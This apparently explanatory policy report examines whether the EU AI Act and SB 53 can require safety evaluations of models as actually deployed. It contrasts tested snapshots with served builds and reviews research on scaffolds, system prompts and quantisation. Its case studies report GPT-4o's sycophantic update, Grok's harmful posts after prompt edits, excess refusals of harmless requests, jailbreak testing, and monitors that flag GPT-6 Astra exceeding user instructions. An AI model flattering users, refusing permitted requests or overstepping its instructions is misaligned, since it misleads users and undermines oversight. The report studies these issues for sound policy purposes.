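# Can the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require evaluations of the model as deployed?

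## The version tested and the version served

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have begun to attach legal duties to them. The version a developer tests often differs from the version people use, because the developer can keep changing the model and the software around it up to release and long afterward. A law that relies on evaluations therefore has to specify which version they must cover.

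The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must also evaluate models "with systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

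California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

### What lies behind a model name

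A model name such as gpt-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, can refer to different versions at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, a reference page for software developers, lists three dated snapshots, or frozen versions, from May, August and November 2024. The plain name points to the August snapshot, but it used to point to the May one, as Vincent Schmalbach recorded in *OpenAI Forks GPT-4 into Separate ChatGPT and API Models*. A business that used "gpt-4o" in its software therefore later got a different version without changing its code. ChatGPT users could get yet another version, because OpenAI kept a separate name, chatgpt-4o-latest, for whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT was running at the time.

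Snapshots let customers hold the model constant, but the model is only one part of the system that answers a question. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a hosted AI system as a configuration that the company's servers assemble when each request arrives. The deployed configuration includes every part of the system that shapes the answer. Businesses usually reach the system through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software call the model.

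| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers acquired in training, which turn input into output | The developer; a host with a copy can compress them | Further training; compression takes far less |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the user's text | The company in its own chatbot; often the business customer in the API | Editing a text |
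| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds them to the input | Whoever runs the application | A new index or search method |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or operate other software | Whoever runs the application, within what the developer offers | A change in the request |
| Classifiers | Separate programs that screen questions and answers | The developer; a cloud host may add its own | Retraining, or a new threshold for blocking |
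| Inference settings | Set how long the model reasons and how much chance enters its wording | The customer, within the developer's limits | One parameter in the request |
| Serving software | Runs the model and converts text and images into a form it can process | Whoever runs the servers | A software update |
| Hardware | Does the calculation | Whoever runs the servers | Moving traffic to other machines |
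| Routing | Determines which model or configuration answers | The company that runs the service | A new rule |

Some of these layers can change in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that since 30 October customers of its Agents API can replace the tools in a session already under way, with some of the new tools available from the next call to the model. Customers using GPT-6 Astra can raise or lower the model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation, though OpenAI no longer lets them set its temperature, the parameter for randomness. On 24 November the company released healthcare configurations of four models, which pair them with a harness for clinical questions and search a dedicated index of medical sources. (A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.)

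More than one party can also control a single layer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that current APIs have only one system prompt slot, which must hold both safety instructions and a scaffold's set-up. Cloud hosts add their own changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. They also found that the hosts Together AI and Groq serve the same openly available OpenAI weights, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision it uses.

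Routing can send a user's prompt to a different model. When paying ChatGPT users reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the service switches to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic built a similar switch into Claude Fable 5 for safety reasons. If its classifiers flag a prompt on a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, the system can refuse the prompt or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that users then see a notice.

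Ristea and Mavroudis state the general problem formally. Let i be an identifier, such as a model name, and c the context in which someone uses it, meaning the time, the user, the region and the type of account. In that context, the identifier refers to a configuration s, written r(i; c) = s. The reference is stable over a set of contexts C only if r(i; c) gives the same s for every c in C. A company can break that stability without intending to deceive, for instance by rolling out an update to some users first, running two variants side by side to compare them, or applying different filters in different countries. For legal purposes, the more useful unit is the build, which is one specific configuration as served at a given time to a given group of users.

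### One model from training to update

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, went through most of the stages at which the tested version and the served version can come to differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's tests and risks, the company first pre-trained the model on text from the internet, other datasets and synthetic data generated by other models. In post-training, it shaped the model into an assistant with the values that Anthropic wants it to have. During this process, Anthropic saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point and which it calls snapshots. It also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training to refuse, classifiers and limits on access.

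When testing starts before a model is finished, the version tested can differ from the version served. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, that it generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A score from an early snapshot describes weights that no customer will use. Anthropic states that the results for Fable 5.1 come from final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. This is a useful default, but a single figure can still include results from other snapshots. In the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Abraham and Bucknall found dangerous-capability scores that were the highest across several internal snapshots, including some with their safeguards removed.

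The test environment can also differ from the deployment environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage. During research, it keeps its frontier models in sandboxes with no live internet access. A model with the same weights may later work on a customer's computer, with tools and connections that the early tests left out.

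External testing adds a timing problem. Anthropic engages external evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It gives these evaluators iterations of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. More time allows a more thorough test, but it also gives the developer more time to change the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version being tested may end up too different from the one released.

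Anthropic released the same weights in two configurations. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 went to vetted people and organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic ran its standard harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1. When it repeated them on claude.ai, its public chatbot, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. So a person on claude.ai, a business that calls Fable 5.1 through the API without a system prompt, and a vetted laboratory each get a different build of the same weights.

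Even a careful card can leave it unclear which safeguards were on. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. The second description fits the results better, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Its refusal training was evidently still in effect, so it would be wrong to read its scores as those of a model without safeguards.

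Developers change safeguards as well as weights after release. Anthropic revised its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 to note that some of its concerns applied to a "prior version" of the safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how often models answer or refuse a fixed set of biology questions. One Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The rise alone does not show whether the safeguards or the weights changed, but a refusal rate measured in October no longer described how the model responded to users.

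What OpenAI serves under a model name can change while the name stays the same. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept the names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Another name, chat-latest, is designed to point to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying users, and OpenAI updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November.

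Some of these changes make the model worse. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. As Ristea and Mavroudis observe, researchers who had tested it a few days earlier therefore could not know whether their findings still held.

### The two questions an evaluation can answer

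Most safety evaluations give a model prompts or tasks and grade its output. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning, as Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. How to interpret a result depends on whether the tester was trying to measure the most the model could do or what users can get from it with the safeguards on.

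The most a model can do matters because someone may get around its safeguards or steal its weights. To measure this, evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. They also need good elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full capabilities. The public product is poorly suited to this. Charnock and colleagues note that its guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities and that limits on the number of requests may leave too little data for a statistically significant result.

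Evaluators need the full deployed configuration to find out what users can get from a model, because a system prompt or a classifier can change the outcome without changing the weights. The outcome may also differ between groups of users, as it does between the public and vetted biologists for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Neither result can substitute for the other. If Fable 5.1 fails a biology task, the model may lack the knowledge or a classifier may have blocked a correct answer, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. If the helpful-only version succeeds, a member of the public might still get only refusals. Testing a version that no customer will use is therefore sometimes right, provided that readers can tell which version was tested and how it relates to the one on sale. Even a test of the model's maximum capability needs to explain that relationship, since a later checkpoint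 or a new tool can raise what the model is able to do.

Researchers have proposed ways to report how the tested versions relate to the deployed model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or that none was. For versions that were not identical, they should state which had the full set of safeguards. If they tested no final version, they should estimate how far its capabilities differ from those of a version they did test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) asks for a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence supports, because systems built around the same model may differ substantially.

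### Three senses of "can require"

The question of whether a law can require an evaluation of the model as deployed has at least two meanings, and the answer may differ between them. Consider a rule that Anthropic must test Fable 5.1 as people use it on claude.ai, with the system prompt and classifiers used there. The law may already require this of every developer it covers, without an authority having to ask. Whether it does depends largely on its wording, including whether "model" means the weights alone or also the software around them. Alternatively, the law might not address this but still give an authority powers broad enough to require such a test in a particular case.

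The remaining sense is whether anyone could verify that the developer had complied. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who examines a model before release and later wants to know whether the public version is the same one. The model's name doesn't establish this, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine API providers gave outsiders a way to match an answer to the evaluated version. A law can therefore require a test when nobody outside the company can check compliance, or fail to require one when checking would be easy. The discussion below covers what the laws already require, then what the authorities could require under their powers, and finally what anyone could verify.

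## How much an evaluation result changes with the configuration

To measure how much a configuration matters, a researcher has to hold the weights fixed and change one of the other layers. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which first appeared in March 2026, did this by changing the scaffold. It used the February 2026 versions of six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

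The models answered four fixed sets of test questions, called benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set tests whether it agrees with whatever opinion the user has stated. These three are multiple-choice. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look harmful.

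Each model answered the questions directly and then through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

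Across 60,112 scored answers, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the two-point margin that the researchers had chosen in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Change with ReAct | Change with a critic | Change with map-reduce |
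|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

*Changes are in percentage points, from *Safety Under Scaffolding*.*

Some changes on individual benchmarks were larger than the averages over all four. With the critic, GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ, while DeepSeek gained 9.7 on TruthfulQA. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Because map-reduce moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, no standard correction could convert a bare model's score into its score with a scaffold.

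The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its length. In a follow-up, the models went through a chain of four calls in which only the instructions changed. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points. Instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. With these instructions, the models more often replied that the answer was unknown, even when it was in the passage.

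The scaffolds were plain ones built for the experiment, without the retrieval and custom prompts of commercial products. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, but the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points with Opus left out. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so the figures don't measure how much a scaffold changes the results of a biological or cyber capability test.

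### The form of the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* measured the effect of question format in a separate experiment. Five models answered 220 matched items twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as open questions. On the safety benchmarks, removing the answer options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. The open format lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and made no significant difference on factual questions about AI.

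A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, whereas another language model judged the open ones. The gap between the scores on the two formats therefore includes the difference between two scoring methods, and a higher score on open questions does not mean that the model became safer. The gap also varies by model. On sycophancy, it was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus, which was enough to reverse their ranking.

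Format also accounts for part of the map-reduce result. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options from the parts. Restoring them recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA for four models, but none of it for Llama. In the format experiment, a different scaffold that gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice items, the same number as direct questioning. An evaluator who sees a score change under a scaffold should therefore check whether the model still received the same question.

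### System prompts and personas

A system prompt can make a model refuse more requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. They calculate

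d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse anything.

Researchers gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each in a vague, an explicit and a very explicit form. The average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and every model showed a difference in this direction. Models refused more when the prompts were more explicit, but d′, which measures how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, the signal detection formulas imply that switching from the answering prompt to the refusing prompt raises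 refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

Differences between models explained far more of the variation in d′ than differences between prompts did. A test under one prompt may therefore give some indication of how well the model discriminates under another, even though its refusal rate does not carry over. The evidence is much stronger for small open models than for the leading ones, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 distinct requests, while the others answered 850.

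A single prompt can produce a larger change. *PsychoSafe* (2026) added a safety prompt to a model and tested it on XSTest. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe requests rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. A developer could report the first increase as a safety improvement, but users would also notice the second. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models handle questions about biological research, uses one neutral system prompt for its main comparison and specified four alternatives in advance to check how far the results depended on that prompt.

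Personas add a further difficulty because the same persona can be more or less safe depending on how developers create it. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when Llama-3.1-8B was given it in a prompt. But it gave the highest share of unsafe answers of any steered persona when it was created by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal numerical values as it writes. A regulator could not tell from a description such as "friendly assistant" which method a company was using.

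### Compressed copies and further training

Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, and many models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared such copies of three small models with their originals and found two changes in opposite directions.

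Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance barely changed on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, an automated judge rated 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's continuations harmful, against 18.0% of the original's. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

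The overall rate did not change for any of the 8-bit copies, although the judge's verdict changed on between 3% and 10% of individual prompts. Kaya also altered the weights by random amounts of the same size as the 4-bit rounding error, and the average effect was close to zero. The effect of 4-bit rounding therefore depended on its particular pattern, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The popular Q4_K_M format did not change the overall rate for Llama or Qwen2.5. An earlier audit that Kaya cites found that refusal rates shifted by up to 57 points in some formats but never by more than 3 in Q4_K_M.

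A host can also compress the KV cache, the model's working memory of a conversation, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. At 4 bits, the rates changed by less than five points. Mistral-7B's fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model answered a fifth of the requests it had refused at full precision. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. A rule that identified a build by its weights alone would treat the compressed and uncompressed versions as the same build.

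Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, alters the weights. *PsychoSafe* compared its original model with a fine-tuned version under three system-prompt settings. The fine-tuned version refused between 3.6% and 9.2% of safe requests, while the original refused 24.0% with the safety prompt. Fine-tuning for safety thus avoided the rise in needless refusals that the prompt had caused. The comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a business fine-tunes a model for some other purpose, which may weaken its refusals.

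### One model, two capability scores

Capability scores can depend even more on the configuration. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals. On 3 September 2026, Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a custom adapter.

Both harnesses come from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so that all developers' models work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

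The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, since 62.7% came at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". At "max", Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" effort to 62.7% at "max". With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". The higher headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

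ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and plans to publish both. Readers can easily confuse them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had run in the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

### The most capable version or the served build

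If results vary this much, evaluators have to decide which configuration to test. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues for testing versions specially trained in a dangerous skill, such as designing a novel biological weapon, to learn how far someone could push the model. He thinks companies underestimate the risk without this testing. According to him, only OpenAI had committed to it, and he couldn't tell from the public record whether OpenAI was following through.

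The appeal of this approach is that one test could cover many products. Write S(w, k, b, g) for the score that weights w reach with tools and scaffold k, computing budget b and safeguards g. The argument is that

S(w, k′, b′, g) ≤ S(w, k, b, none),

where the left side is a served build and the right side is the least restricted version. If that version fails at a dangerous task, every served build on the left should fail too. This holds when the weights have the same underlying abilities, the tested tools and budget are at least as good as the served ones, and the safeguards only block answers. The evaluator must also have found a good way to use those tools.

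Astra is an example of how the inequality can fail. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness, even at maximum reasoning effort, would have reported a ceiling of 62.7% for a model that could reach 99.9%. More reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score, either. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, so evaluators have to search across settings to find the ceiling.

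One commenter on Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist on release day, because people go on building better scaffolds and fine-tuning for new tasks. Adler accepted the point about scaffolding but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test those either. His reply justifies testing the strongest version now available, but the model may still become more capable with later scaffolds or fine-tuning. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, which offers guidance for AI laboratories, recommends setting danger thresholds with a safety buffer, partly in case the laboratory has failed to bring out everything the model can do. Judging by the Astra figures, that buffer might have to be very large.

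Many developers publish too little for anyone to judge how hard they tried to elicit their models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions, and Google DeepMind described scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of such methods from the other five.

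People who want tests of the served build point to effects on users. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults for 14 days as they used a companion app running on one fixed snapshot of GPT-4.1. Participants who already had problems such as depression or loneliness showed less stable patterns of risky conversation than the healthy group. In interviews with other users, the character's personality also emerged as a factor. *Beyond Her* did not compare configurations under controlled conditions, but it concludes that companion apps need safety evaluations on deployed models. Testing the snapshot alone would have left out both the character and users' long relationship with it.

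The served build also matters more as models become more capable. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the usual safety argument as a claim that the model is unable to do dangerous things. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, told Transformer that he expected such arguments to fail within a year. A developer would then have to argue that the model cannot do harm under particular conditions, and an evaluator can check that only under those conditions.

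A good result on the served build may not hold in other configurations. If the build's safety depends on the system prompt, a business customer who writes another prompt may get a different refusal rate. If it depends on classifiers, the result does not cover stolen weights, which can be run without them. Kaya notes that anyone with a copy of openly released weights can remove the safety training directly. A company may also run dozens of builds at once, and a test of one is little evidence about the others unless someone can explain how they differ.

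Which configuration to test therefore depends on the kind of risk and on the first result. For dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to start with the least restricted version of the model and the best available tools. If the model clearly fails at the dangerous task under those conditions, the developer may not need to repeat the test on every weaker build, provided those builds differ only in ways that don't make the model more capable.

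| How the served build differs from the version tested | Does a failed test of dangerous capability still count? |
|---|---|
| It adds refusals, classifiers or access limits | Yes, if these only block answers |
| It has better tools or a better scaffold | No; retest with them |
| It can use more inference compute | Not unless the test covered that budget |
| It has had further training | Not without evidence that the training left the ability unchanged |
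| It is a compressed copy | Probably, but its refusals need their own test |

This reasoning does not apply to sycophancy, bias or excessive refusal, because those are tendencies rather than abilities, and the least restricted version of a model may not be the worst case. A safety prompt made the model in *PsychoSafe* refuse more harmless requests, and a scaffold made Opus more sycophantic. Tests without that prompt or scaffold would have missed these problems.

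When the least restricted version succeeds at a dangerous task, the developer's case for safety depends on the safeguards, so the evaluator has to attack the deployed version with them on. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a version without refusals or classifiers also helps evaluators estimate how much protection these safeguards provide. That comparison requires both versions to have the same weights, tools and computing budget. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit a classifier for the model's failure at a task when a weaker scaffold caused it.

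## Four releases that reached users in more than one form

Companies that release a model may change several layers of its configuration at once, whereas researchers who study configurations change one at a time and record which one. Outsiders usually depend on the company's own account to learn what changed. For the following four releases, those accounts range from a detailed post-mortem to short statements on social media.

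### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began sending an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and completed the rollout the next day. It had often updated the model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024.

For each update, OpenAI tests several candidate changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April candidates concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

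The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which cover personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version so that the company can compare reactions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these doubts, and later said this decision was wrong.

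No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. As far as the post-mortem shows, OpenAI evaluated the same model it released, so testing the right version was not enough to catch the sycophancy. Part of the effect may also have come from outside the weights. OpenAI found cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. A test on accounts without history could miss such cases.

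Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, OpenAI had served the old model, the new one, the new one with an edited prompt and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI does not describe any separate tests of the edited prompt.

Users found the fault with little information about what had changed. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. The company later admitted that its release notes lacked detail. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that users complained of an obsequious model. By 30 April, the technology blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience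 at 500 million people a week. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Grok, May 2025 to January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's account. Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions.

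Grok kept its public name when someone changed its prompt, and people on X noticed the odd answers before xAI explained them. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Evaluations therefore probably did not cover the altered prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

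xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and promised stricter checks on changes. It remained hard to tell which answers the altered prompt had caused. Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. In The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company had not clarified whether that answer was connected to the change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI did attribute it to the change. The two reports may simply date from different days, but both had to rely on xAI for the answer.

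In July 2025, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X, and xAI removed the instruction. xAI later blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, not the underlying language model. Outsiders could see the edits to the published prompt, but they could not inspect that code or confirm which instructions were running when the posts appeared.

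The cause of the next incident is less clear. From late December 2025, users on X got Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. In January 2026, X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Public reports establish which service produced the images, but not which version of it. The cause could have been the image model, its instructions, a missing filter or the editing feature that gave users access to the model. The January restrictions do not show which it was, because a company can limit access or add a filter without changing the model.

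### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited number of organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the version released to the public can review code and fix flaws but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates how an attacker could use a flaw.

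OpenAI gives selected users more access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, starting with a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, according to Qiaeru's blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Wider access follows through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks and 7.4% of tasks simulating an authorised attack with standard access, compared with 92% and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. Some blocks remain with Daybreak Blue, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

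OpenAI calls the model GPT-6 Astra in each case and uses a separate name only for the type of access. Accounts that it considers high-risk get a version that refuses a broader range of requests. Safeguards also depend on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI runs a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI does not use this monitor in its Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

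The system card draws on tests of many of these versions, and of some that no customer receives.

| Test | Version of Astra tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | Production safeguards off | 100% |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein | Safety-trained model and helpful-only model | 0.40 and 0.35 (higher is better) |
| Refusing harmful biology requests | A safeguarded configuration | Refused 82.9%; allowed 95.3% of harmless requests |
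| Avoiding unintended harm in office software | Without and with the default rules on asking the user for approval | Harmful outcomes in 3.4% and 3.0% of cases |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | OpenAI's own coding harness and system prompt | Serious misbehaviour flagged in 34 of 54,218 tasks |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | Standard access and Daybreak Blue | 2.4% and 92% |

*Results from the system card; the launch post specifies the safeguards for ExploitBench.*

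OpenAI has described the version behind its headline cyber results in two ways. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the release, attributes the results in its charts to Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". In the launch post, OpenAI attributes the perfect ExploitBench score to a model without production safeguards. The two configurations differ because Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards on. OpenAI may have run the benchmark both ways. Either description would warn readers that the public version cannot do what the score suggests.

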